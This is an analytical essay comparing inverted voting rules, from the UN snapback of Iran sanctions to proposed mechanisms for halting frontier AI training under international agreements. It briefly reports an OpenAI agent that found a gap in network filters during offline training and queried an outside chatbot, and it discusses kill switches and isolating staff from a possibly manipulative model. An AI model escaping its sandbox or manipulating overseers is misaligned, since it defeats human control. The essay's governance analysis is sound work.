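Under paragraph 11, any state participating in the deal can notify the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. Under paragraph 12, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day unless the Council adopts that resolution.

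Stopping the sanctions therefore takes nine votes and no veto. They return if seven of the 15 members do not vote for relief, which leaves only eight votes in favour, or if a single permanent member votes against it. Russia and China cannot veto the return of sanctions, but the United States, Britain and France can each veto relief. Lifting the sanctions again takes another resolution, which any of those three can also veto.

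Western governments wanted this because, under the ordinary rule, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore the sanctions after a breach.

Russia and China gave up their veto on this one question, but the resolution limited that concession. Snapback could restore only the sanctions in six earlier resolutions, and these would not apply retroactively to contracts that firms had already signed with Iran. If nobody used it, snapback would expire with the rest of the resolution on 18 October 2025. Under paragraph 27, the deal's provisions set no precedent for other states. The resolution also notes Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments, so any state that used snapback risked ending the deal.

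The same resolution contained a second inverted rule, which favoured trade with Iran. When a commission of the deal's participants recommended approving certain nuclear-related sales, the approval took effect unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. Russia or China could therefore protect a sale by vetoing that resolution.

### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Two years later it tried to restore UN sanctions too. *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020), by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, describes the events. On 14 August 2020 the Council rejected an American draft to extend restrictions on arms sales to Iran, which only the Dominican Republic supported. On 20 August Mike Pompeo, the US Secretary of State, delivered a snapback notice to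 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and to Indonesia, which held the Council presidency.

The dispute was about whether the United States could still complain. Craft (2020), then the US ambassador to the UN, set out the American case in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*. Paragraph 10 of the resolution names the United States among the "JCPOA participants" (JCPOA is the deal's official abbreviation), and paragraph 11 gives the right to complain to any "JCPOA participant State". Craft argued that the drafters had considered who should have this right, because the word "State" excludes the EU. They could have restricted it to states still honouring the deal, but did not. She also argued that the deal was a non-binding political arrangement, so leaving it could not change a binding Council resolution.

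Thirteen of the other 14 members wrote to the president that the United States had lost the right by withdrawing. On the wording alone, the American argument was stronger than that count suggests. But it would have let a government that had abandoned the deal end it for the states that remained, which is hard to reconcile with the word "participant".

The resolution does not say who decides whether a notice is valid. On 25 August Indonesia told the Council that it could take no further action without consensus among the members, and nobody submitted the draft resolution that paragraph 11 requires. The United States held that this inaction restored the sanctions, because the Council had not voted to keep them lifted. On 19 September Pompeo announced that "virtually all UN sanctions have returned" (the Arms Control Association's *UN Defies United States on Sanctions Snapback*). Guterres answered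 that it was not for the Secretary-General "to proceed as if no such uncertainty exists" (The Independent's *UN chief*), and withheld the administrative support that UN sanctions depend on.

In 2020, opponents of restoring the sanctions did not need to pass a resolution to keep them lifted, which the United States would have vetoed, because they denied that the process had begun. Silence counts as consent only after someone has made a valid proposal, and the other members treated their own silence as a sign that no one had.

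### Thirty days in 2025

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal. They had started its dispute process against Iran in January 2020 but then suspended it. For five years they put off a snapback notice while Iran moved further beyond the deal's limits. In June 2025 the board of the IAEA found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the agency.

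Snapback would expire on 18 October, so the three governments had to give notice by mid-September. They also wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council presidency in October, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). Indonesia's refusal to act in 2020 had shown how much the president's cooperation could matter. The expiry date probably also helps explain why the three governments acted at all, because waiting longer meant losing the option. By contrast, a government's right to request an inspection over a suspected chemical weapons violation doesn't expire.

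| Date (2025) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 28 August | Britain, France and Germany notify the Council |
| 2 September | China, Iran and Russia reject the notice in a joint letter |
| 8 September | South Korea, as Council president, introduces a draft to keep the sanctions lifted |
| 9 September | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
| 19 September | The Council rejects South Korea's draft |
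| 26 September | The Council rejects a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the deal by six months |
| 27 September, 8 p.m. in New York | The sanctions return |

The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, which was midnight Greenwich Mean Time, so some accounts date the return to 27 September and others to the 28th.

The notice cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit. The stockpile included several hundred kilograms enriched to 60%, which nobody outside Iran could locate after the bombing. The three governments offered to extend the resolution if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for that uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Under paragraph 13, a government that has given notice can call off snapback by telling the Council within the 30 days that the issue is resolved, so the two sides could also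 use the objection window to bargain. The bargaining produced the Cairo agreement, much as the threat of an EU fine drew promises from Spain and Portugal in 2016. But the agreement set Iran no deadlines, and the 30 days would end before anyone could check whether Iran was carrying it out.

The two votes had the same result, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* and *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

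| Vote on keeping sanctions lifted | Members |
| --- | --- |
| For (4) | Algeria, China, Pakistan, Russia |
| Against (9) | Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Abstained (2) | Guyana, South Korea |

Both attempts to extend sanctions relief fell five votes short, so the Western vetoes made no difference. It did matter that Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions. If the same nine governments had voted for an ordinary resolution restoring the sanctions, they would have had exactly enough votes, but either Russia or China could have vetoed it.

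The second draft would have postponed the decision to 18 April 2026 instead of ending the sanctions for good, but this apparent compromise won over no additional members. Sierra Leone complained that the draft contained no concrete, time-bound steps for Iran to take, and Guyana doubted that a technical extension would be enough to make progress. According to Security Council Report, Russia's first version would have barred the Council from discussing the deal's implementation during the extension, which would have prevented another snapback. Russia and China removed that clause, but Western members remained opposed because the text still required nothing of Iran in return.

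### Whether the three governments could complain

Russia, China and Iran made two legal objections. They argued that Britain, France and Germany had forfeited their rights under the deal by siding with the United States after 2018 and keeping some of their own sanctions on Iran. They also argued that the three European countries had skipped the deal's dispute process, which gives a commission of the participants, their foreign ministers and an advisory board up to 35 days to settle a complaint before it reaches the Council. The United Nations (2025) circulated a letter to members that describes referral to this process as the starting point for snapback.

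The British ambassador replied that a participant's notice of what it believes is significant non-performance is all that paragraph 11 requires.

The forfeiture argument resembles the one that defeated the United States in 2020, but it is weaker here because the three governments never left the deal. Craft's reading, under which the list of participants was fixed for good, would have fully answered the argument. But the three governments could hardly rely on that reading, because they had immediately rejected the American move, as DW's *UN rejects US push to 'snapback' Iran sanctions* (2020) reported.

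The objection about the dispute process is more serious. Paragraph 37 of the deal calls for a notice to describe the complaining government's good-faith efforts to exhaust that process, and the process begun in 2020 had been dormant for years. But the deal is an annex to the resolution, and the binding paragraphs on snapback don't repeat this condition. The three governments seem to have the better reading of the text, though the drafters should have specified in paragraph 11 whether the dispute process had to come first.

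In practice, the UN's own staff settled the question for most purposes. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records the Secretariat's position that the sanctions reapplied on 27 September 2025. It also reports that the sanctions list and the website of the committee that oversees it have returned. In 2020 the Secretariat had done nothing. This time the Council's president had submitted the required draft, the Council had voted on it, and nine members had opposed sanctions relief. Although the rule was automatic, it seems to have depended on most of the Council accepting that someone had properly triggered it.

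### Sanctions that two permanent members call void

Snapback worked as its designers intended, because the sanctions took legal effect on schedule even though Russia and China, both permanent members, opposed them, but it could not make either country apply them. After the vote of 26 September, the Russian ambassador told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Since 18 October 2025, Russia, China and Iran have maintained that Resolution 2231 expired that day and that the Iranian nuclear issue left the Council's agenda as a result.

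The committee that oversees the sanctions has barely functioned. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) recounts that members could not agree who should chair the Council's committees in 2026, so the United States, as Council president in March, acted as chair. By June the committee had not met. Its reports need consensus, and Russia and China objected to one in March and another in June. They also appear to have blocked an American update to the sanctions list and eight nominees for the panel of experts that investigates violations.

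The Council could still discuss the subject, because vetoes don't apply to procedural votes. In both March and June, 11 members voted to go ahead with a meeting, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. But neither meeting had a committee report to discuss.

The panel of experts has fared worse than the committee. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council had gone a year without a panel because appointing one takes consensus. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, which 11 members supported. The mandate was due to end on 26 September, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The committee still formally exists because it has no fixed term, according to The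 Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. Powerful dissenters used ordinary votes on appointments to disable a body that the inverted vote relied on, as happened with the WTO's Appellate Body. Resolution 2231 restored the old sanctions "in the same manner as they applied before", including the old voting rules for running them.

The panel would have been the main source of neutral evidence on who is complying, so the available evidence is limited. Between September 2025 and June 2026 the committee received 13 requests to exempt assets from the freeze, and let all of them through. At least some governments were therefore enforcing the freeze, since otherwise no one would have needed an exemption. The United States accuses Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of the restored sanctions, according to an editorial by VOA,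 the US government's broadcaster. This is one side's claim, though such a delivery would be consistent with Russia's view that no such sanctions exist. The UN measures probably changed less for the United States and Europe, because both already had sanctions of their own.

### Inspectors still shut out

The three European governments had wanted inspectors back, but the sanctions haven't achieved that. As of 19 November 2026, Iran had not let the IAEA into the bombed sites since June 2025, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

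The loss of access came three months before the sanctions returned, so they didn't cause it. Their effect since then is almost impossible to isolate, because Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and more nuclear sites were hit. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The veto on the panel of experts came eight days later.

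Iran says it is shutting out inspectors because of the fighting. The state broadcaster, Press TV, reported in *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) that Iran called routine inspections under continuous attack "irrational" and "materially impracticable". If that is its real objection, the inspectors might still be shut out even if Russia and China had enforced every sanction.

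## Who could order a halt under current AI proposals

No group of states develops frontier AI together under shared rules, so no government has ever voted on halting such a project. The only proposals for one are a few non-binding drafts by researchers.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed proposal. MIRI is a research group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Under the proposed treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs worldwide. The treaty would not create a joint AI project, though Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored project might be one condition for lifting the ban.

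Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes the closest thing to a joint AI project. A consortium of nine democracies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human work more cheaply than people. The author calls the note a work in progress and expects the details to be wrong.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project under the US government alone.

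| Proposal | Who can order a halt | Who can prevent or end it | Speed | How work resumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China treaty | The treaty's technical body | The United States or China, by veto | No deadline for the order or the veto | The technical body decides that it is safe |
| Nine-country consortium | By default, a majority of votes, so the United States alone | The United States, with 52% of votes | No deadline | No procedure |
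| Safety institutes' treaty | The institutes make a finding, and governments carry out the pause | No vote, but a government could fail to act | No deadline | No procedure |
| US government project | Any member of the technical staff, or the president | Senior staff, then an expert board | At once | The board votes after seeing a safety case |

### A veto that changes sides

The US–China treaty bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps counted to measure a run's size. That limit is slightly below the amount used to train some leading models of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission, and a pause order would mainly affect these runs.

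Before such a run starts, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. The technical body sees the code and data, and can ask for copies of the model during training. If the body finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", Article IV lets it pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it decides that continuing is safe. But Article III gives each member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, a veto over the technical body's decisions.

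A pause order therefore stands unless a Council member rejects it. This is an inverted rule with a rejection threshold of one, like a silence procedure. Article III does not bar a government from vetoing the pause of a run on its own territory, so that government can block the order, as losing governments could block GATT rulings.

China can also prevent an American training run by withholding its approval, but once the run has started, the United States can keep it going by vetoing a pause. A government that understood this would probably be stricter about approvals. It could also ask for changes before approving a run, since Article IV lets inspectors require modifications.

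Scher and colleagues allow for enlarging the Council, but adding members would make it more likely that someone vetoes a pause. If each member independently had a 20% chance of vetoing a given pause, the pause would survive 64% of the time with two members and 33% with five. The real effect would probably be smaller, because a government has much more reason to protect its own training run than someone else's.

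With two members, the rejection threshold can only be one or two votes. At two, the rule becomes negative consensus, so if the technical body ordered a pause to an American run, China could keep it paused indefinitely. Neither country seems likely to sign that.

Scher and colleagues can reasonably argue that the veto concedes little, because no agreement would work without both countries and either could leave, but leaving would be much harder than using a veto. A veto would only anger the other government, while Article XV requires a government that leaves to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable.

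### When a government could use its veto

Articles III and IV set no deadline for a veto and do not specify whether a pause takes effect immediately or only after Council members have had time to object. The commentary on Article III supports the first reading, because it describes the technical body's ability to decide quickly as an advantage of the design, though it adds that that body's decisions must survive a possible veto.

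The difference matters because training can be fast. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, 1,000 of them would take about 12 days. If a pause took effect only after a ten-day objection window, like the one for EU deficit fines, most of that run would already be over.

If members can veto an immediate pause as soon as it begins, the host government could restart the run within minutes, before anyone had looked at the evidence. If there is no deadline for the veto, the government could instead wait for months, using the threat of a veto to bargain with the technical body over the terms for resuming.

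Vetoes could conflict over whether a paused run may resume. The technical body's finding that a run may safely continue is also one of its decisions, so either Council member could presumably veto it. If the technical body paused a run in a third country and later cleared it, China could veto the clearance and the United States could then veto the original pause. Article III has no rule for deciding which veto counts.

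### Thirty days of emergency limits

The Director-General, who heads the technical body, has a separate emergency power. If inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size at which chip clusters must be monitored, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it by consensus.

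The Director-General could also use this power to stop a run already under way. Suppose a developer is partway through a permitted run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Director-General lowers the ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23. The run now exceeds the limit, so its host government presumably has to stop it. After 30 days, either the United States or China can restore the old limit by refusing to approve the new one. This is a blunt way to stop one developer, because the lower limit would apply to every run of that size in every member country.

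It isn't clear whether the emergency change can be vetoed during the 30 days. Article III provides that such changes "remain in effect for thirty days", which suggests that it can't. But the general veto covers all the technical body's decisions, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes emergency updates lasting "up to" 30 days, which would be consistent with a veto ending them early. If the change can't be vetoed, the Director-General can impose a new limit worldwide for 30 days but can't keep a single run paused, even briefly, when its host objects.

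Article III also does not settle whether the Director-General may reissue the same change on day 31. Repeated renewals would make a one-month power permanent, but without them a government that opposed the new limit would only have to wait for it to expire.

The emergency power also requires a sitting Director-General. The Council appoints the Director-General by consensus for a four-year term, renewable once, and Article III doesn't let an outgoing Director-General stay until a successor arrives. Either government could therefore leave the post empty by blocking an appointment, much as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. The Council also adopts the technical body's budget by consensus.

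Under Article VII, the owner of a group of chips must also switch them off if the technical body concludes that it can't verify what they are doing. The treaty raises the possibility of chips that the Council could disable remotely, but that would presumably require both governments' agreement.

### What the other government could do after a veto

If the technical body pauses an American run, the United States vetoes the pause, and China thinks the run is dangerous, China can ask for a challenge inspection. The Council must approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States can block it. Scher and colleagues present these inspections as modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their proposal keeps the name and the short notice, with access due within 24 hours, but it requires approval that the accused government can withhold, whereas an inspection under the Convention goes ahead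 unless states vote to stop it.

China could instead ask the Council to find a violation, but that also takes consensus, and it isn't obvious that there is one, since the United States used a power the treaty gives it. China therefore cannot obtain the Council's remedies, such as more monitoring or a call for sanctions.

China would be left with its own intelligence and Article XII, which authorises governments to act alone against an attempt to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Sanctions and other peaceful measures should normally come first, but the article allows cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort. It is doubtful whether the article covers a run whose pause the host has lawfully vetoed. Scher and colleagues hope that the treaty's short deadlines will lead governments to wait for a ruling before acting. A veto by the accused would make governments much less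 likely to wait, because it can prevent any ruling.

### A consortium with a majority owner

In Forethought's design, votes are proportional to shares. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) hold 15% between them. Another 10% is for countries that respect the project's limits on training, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and, in the main proposal, the agreement of six of the nine founders. The draft treaty in the appendix omits the requirement for the founders' agreement.

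The list of major decisions includes deploying a model but not halting a training run. By default, then, the United States could order a halt by itself, and the other members could not order one without it even if they all agreed.

Members might limit this by writing conditions for halting into a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties further development to safety measures. Two thirds of the votes must approve the policy. But the appendix also treats enforcement of the project's agreements as a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement with its 52%, even if everyone else thought it was breaking the policy.

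A model stays unreleased until two thirds agree, so the default for deployment is more cautious. Withdrawing a model already in use may be harder. If withdrawal counts as a deployment decision, it also needs two thirds, and the United States alone could keep the model in use.

The effect of the two-thirds threshold also depends on how the project counts votes. Before any investor buys into the 23%, members hold only 77% of the shares. If the threshold applies to those shares, the United States has 67.5% and can make a major decision alone, unless the founders' separate vote applies. If it applies to all shares, the nine founders together have 67%, which is barely enough. A proposal that nobody else supported would then fail without the support of even one average-sized founder. Depending on the counting rule, the other founders could therefore have no power over deployment, or almost every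 one of them could have a veto.

The strongest check on the United States is a set of physical kill switches in the project's data centres, which the leaders of all nine founders could access. The switches are meant to stop the United States from taking over the machines after AGI arrives. Forethought doesn't specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, any of the nine governments could halt the project in seconds, whatever the voting rules and without evidence from a technical body.

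Restarting the work after a shutdown could be slow. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, if that proves technically feasible, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt it. If restarting required decrypting the model again, one government could stop the work and four could prevent it from resuming.

### Institutes that find and governments that pause

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend has the simplest procedure for a halt. AI safety institutes would test large models during development. If they determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states "should ensure its development is paused". In the abstract, the institutes have the authority to pause development, but the recommendations leave enforcement to governments.

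The recommendations include no vote that an objecting government could win, which makes them look stronger than the US–China draft. But they also don't establish whose finding counts when institutes disagree, for example if Britain's institute finds an American model unacceptably dangerous and the American institute does not. In practice the American institute's view would probably prevail, because only the institute in the developer's own country may get the access and security clearance that the most revealing tests require.

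The burden of proof is unsettled too. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model is acceptably safe, which puts the burden on the developer. But governments have to pause development only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. If an institute can't decide, neither condition is met, and this could happen often because the science of testing models is immature. Luca Righetti, a researcher whose argument the review discusses, recommends designing tests around results that would unambiguously persuade policymakers that a pause was justified. One such test is a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon.

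Scholefield and colleagues also reject the exemption that some other proposals give to an international research institute. Their rule would therefore apply to a joint AI project, and outside testers could find against it.

### A halt that any engineer could start

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any junior technical staff member could halt a training run, because junior staff may be the first to notice a danger. They would tell a designated colleague, whose job is to carry out the instruction and who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might then have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within an hour, and a credible threat would reach the board a few hours later. The president could also order a halt, but would have to go through the same colleague because the data centre would have no outside connection for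 a remote switch.

To resume training, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority of the board to approve it. On a board of five, the size of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a two-thirds supermajority is four votes, so any two members could keep the run paused by not voting to resume.

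That is an inverted rule with a rejection threshold of four out of five. It is the closest of the halts in these proposals to the strong inverted rules in the WTO and the EU, although the voters are experts who all answer to one country.

But another rule in the proposal favours resuming, since longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior staff. If the board splits three to two in favour of resuming, it has too few votes to resume and no majority for extending the pause. The requirement for a safety case suggests that the run would stay paused, but a real charter would have to settle this.

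Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that an employee could use the power to halt a run for sabotage, and offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause. The risk would be greater in a joint AI project, because a government could halt a run through an engineer it had sent. Requiring senior approval of a halt within an hour would limit the damage from a false alarm, but wouldn't stop someone from raising another.

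### Rules built into the chips

All these halts depend on someone obeying an order. *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines AI chips with a built-in processor that could enforce agreed rules. Governments would need a way to update those rules, such as consensus among designated approvers or a supermajority. The paper also discusses updates that expire and a baseline set of rules as a fallback.

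Licences that expire could reverse the default for a halt. Some related designs would let a chip operate only while it has a licence, which someone must renew periodically. If renewal required every approver's consent, the chips would stop without a vote whenever one approver let the licence lapse. Such a halt would be very fast and hard to defy, but each approver would have a veto over continuing, and a government could use its veto to extract concessions unrelated to safety. If renewal required a supermajority instead, one government couldn't stop the chips alone, but a large enough minority could.

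### What existing law requires

Current law offers little precedent for how to halt AI work. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international principles, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain binding provisions on stopping: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law on labelling AI output. None of the seven is an agreement between governments on a joint project, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve and when work may resume.

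Even the binding provisions often stop something other than the AI system, and only three, in the EU, Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. The EU requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure, but no public authority has the power to use it. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because no dedicated body is responsible for it.

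The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, goes further on some points. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a defined type of incident, and would require the developer to preserve the model and its operating data. It doesn't set a sequence for the shutdown steps. The bill had not become law when Perez wrote in October.

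Coordination matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks through other software. The model and the program that directs it usually run on different companies' servers. If one company stops the model, instructions the model has already sent may still be carried out, and if another shuts down the program, someone can restart it elsewhere. A vote to halt a deployment would therefore have to bind several operators, while halting a training run may require an order to only one.

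Legal authority to order a halt may not be enough either. Perez also used two language models to classify reported incidents of AI harm. In 632 of them, someone could have stopped the system with a power or technology that was missing. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these cases, but in 30 of the 35 involving autonomous systems, the technology was missing. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about frontier models, but they are still a reason to test whether a halt works before relying on the power to order one.

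The US government recently caused a halt without using an AI law or holding a vote. On 12 June 2026 it cited national security and ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic had 90 minutes to act, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. The company couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

Anthropic objected that the safety flaw behind the order was narrow and already known. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Access returned in stages after the company trained a filter to block the flaw, and the public model was available worldwide again on 1 July. The order is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it set any conditions for restarting.

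## An inverted halt rule for a joint AI project, worked through

States designing a halt rule for a joint AI project could learn from six existing inverted rules.

| Case | Proposer | Rejection threshold | Objection window | During the window | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WTO ruling | Panel | All members | 20 to 60 days | The disputed measure continues | Members have never rejected one, but losers have stalled about 34 by appealing |
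| EU deficit fine | European Commission | 72% of voting states with 65% of their population | 10 days | The government pays nothing | Two fines of zero, in 2016 |
| EU import duty | European Commission | 55% of states with 65% of the population | One committee vote, plus about four weeks if there is an appeal | Provisional duties can already apply | Routine |
| Closing a euro-area bank | Single Resolution Board | The Commission alone, or 14 of 27 governments if the Commission asks them | 24 hours | The plan waits | Three banks in ten years |
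| Chemical weapons inspection | Any member state | 31 of 41 Council members | 12 hours | Inspectors prepare | Never used |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | A state in the nuclear deal | 9 of 15 Security Council members, with no veto | 30 days | Sanctions stay lifted | Used once, in 2025 |

In all six cases, the proposal itself doesn't bind anyone while members can still reject it. Lawyers call this suspensive effect. The provisional import duty comes closest to an exception. The alternative is immediate effect, where a measure applies from the start and an objection can only end it.

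### Why a halt can't wait for the window to close

According to its *Control Room*, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The EU's ten-day window for blocking deficit fines is about 25,000 times as long.

Detecting a problem and deciding what to do take longer than 35 seconds. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person started checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours. OpenAI kept training and evaluation of its most capable models paused until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent layers of blocking.

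If the same thing had happened in a joint project with a ten-day suspensive window, the agent could have kept its internet access until 30 September. The wait would have lasted about as long as OpenAI took to investigate, repair the fault and restart.

An inverted rule can be slower than an ordinary vote if the halt takes effect only after the objection window closes. If seven of ten governments approve a halt by day four, an ordinary vote stops the run that day, while an inverted vote with a ten-day window stops it on day ten. The window also gives a developer or government that dislikes the halt time to finish the run or copy the model. Unless the halt binds during the window, inverting the vote saves little time. It could still change which halts pass, but many would come too late to help.

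Making a halt take effect immediately also gives governments more time to consider whether to object. The EU allows only 24 hours to object to a bank's closure because the bank may collapse in the meantime. Once a training run has stopped, a longer window delays work but doesn't prolong the danger.

OpenAI adopted something like an inverted rule with a suspensive window for its own staff in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that under the new procedures, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run. In September OpenAI took about two hours longer than that to pause a run, though staff may have first judged the alert harmless, or the procedure may not yet have covered that run. Ten governments are unlikely to be faster than one company dealing with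 its own systems, which is another reason to stop first and vote afterwards.

### A halt rule for ten members

Here is one possible design. The numbers are illustrative, and no project has tried them.

- The technical body issues a halt recommendation, and whoever operates the machines must stop the run or deployment at once.
- Members have 72 hours to lift the halt. This takes seven votes out of all ten members, so a government that abstains or doesn't reply helps to keep the halt in place. The host, meaning the member on whose territory the computers stand, votes like any other.
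- If members don't lift it, the halt expires 30 days after the recommendation. The technical body can withdraw it earlier, or renew it with a fresh finding, which opens another 72-hour window.
- If members do lift it, the technical body can't halt the same run again without new evidence.

Four members are enough to keep a halt in place (10 − 7 + 1). Halts take effect immediately, so without the ban on repeating them, the technical body could keep a run stopped by issuing the same recommendation every three days, however the members voted.

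### Three alarms

Suppose the technical body correctly finds that a model in training has reached the internet, as OpenAI's agent did. The operators stop the run within a minute or so. Two governments vote to lift the halt because the delay is expensive, but the other eight don't, so it stands. Engineers close the gap, the technical body tests the repair, and it withdraws the halt on day 11. If the project had instead required seven votes to impose a halt, the model would have stayed online until the seventh government voted for one.

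Now suppose the monitoring software has misread a harmless test. Engineers explain the mistake on the first day, and the technical body should then withdraw the halt. If it refuses, seven of the ten governments can overrule it by the end of the third day. But if four are undecided or don't answer, the project could lose a month. After 72 hours, even all ten together couldn't restart the run, so it would be sensible to let them lift a halt unanimously at any time.

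In the hardest case, the alarm is true and the host opposes the halt. To lift it, the host needs six of the other nine members to vote with it. With only three allies, it has four votes and loses. The members could make the halt harder to lift by taking away the host's vote and keeping the threshold at seven. Three of the other nine could then keep the halt in place, instead of the four needed when the host votes. However, a government asked to host the project and provide its land and electricity may refuse to join on those terms.

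The host could still try to win over three more governments, but it would have only three days to do so under this design. It could also leave the project or switch the machines back on.

### Who gains from a different threshold

In the ten-state example at the start, each government independently backs a sound proposal with probability 0.6 and a mistaken one with probability 0.3. The next table applies those probabilities to true and false alarms, assuming that members take the full 72 hours to lift a halt and that the technical body never withdraws or renews one.

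| Votes needed to lift | True alarms that survive | False alarms that survive | Average days lost per false alarm | Who gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.6% | Almost none | 3 | The host, and any other member that wants the run to continue |
| Seven | 95% | 35% | 12 | The technical body, if any four members back it or stay silent |
| All ten | 99.99% | 97% | 29 | The technical body, and any single member that wants the run stopped |

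If one vote is enough to end a halt, the host can end it within minutes unless the charter sets a minimum period. The halt still has some value, because a government that restarts a run against technical advice has to do so openly and would take the blame if something went wrong.

If all ten members must agree to lift a halt, one member can keep it in place for the full 30 days. That member might share the technical body's concern, or it might have a competing AI industry at home. The host has the most to lose under this rule and would probably refuse to sign it.

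The threshold of seven is a compromise, and its effect depends on who the members are. A host that leads a bloc of seven can lift any halt, but a host with four determined rivals cannot lift one without the technical body's help. Governments negotiating such a project should therefore look at the membership list before they argue about the threshold.

### Expiry or a vote to restart

Under the design above, work resumes after 30 days unless the technical body renews the halt. The alternative is to keep the run stopped until members vote to restart it.

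Requiring seven votes to restart the run is equivalent to leaving the 72-hour window open forever. Any four members could keep the run stopped, even after the technical body had declared it safe. This benefits members that want a long halt, including those with commercial reasons. The restored UN sanctions on Iran are similarly hard to lift.

Expiry favours the host, which only has to persuade the technical body not to renew the halt and can then restart the run without anyone's vote. A determined technical body can keep a run stopped for months, provided that at least four members don't vote to lift each renewal. But it has to produce a new finding every month, and if it is short of staff or under pressure, it can let the halt lapse by doing nothing.

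OpenAI used neither rule for its September pause. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and run further attack tests, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). After 11 days, work restarted in offline environments, Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and feedback.

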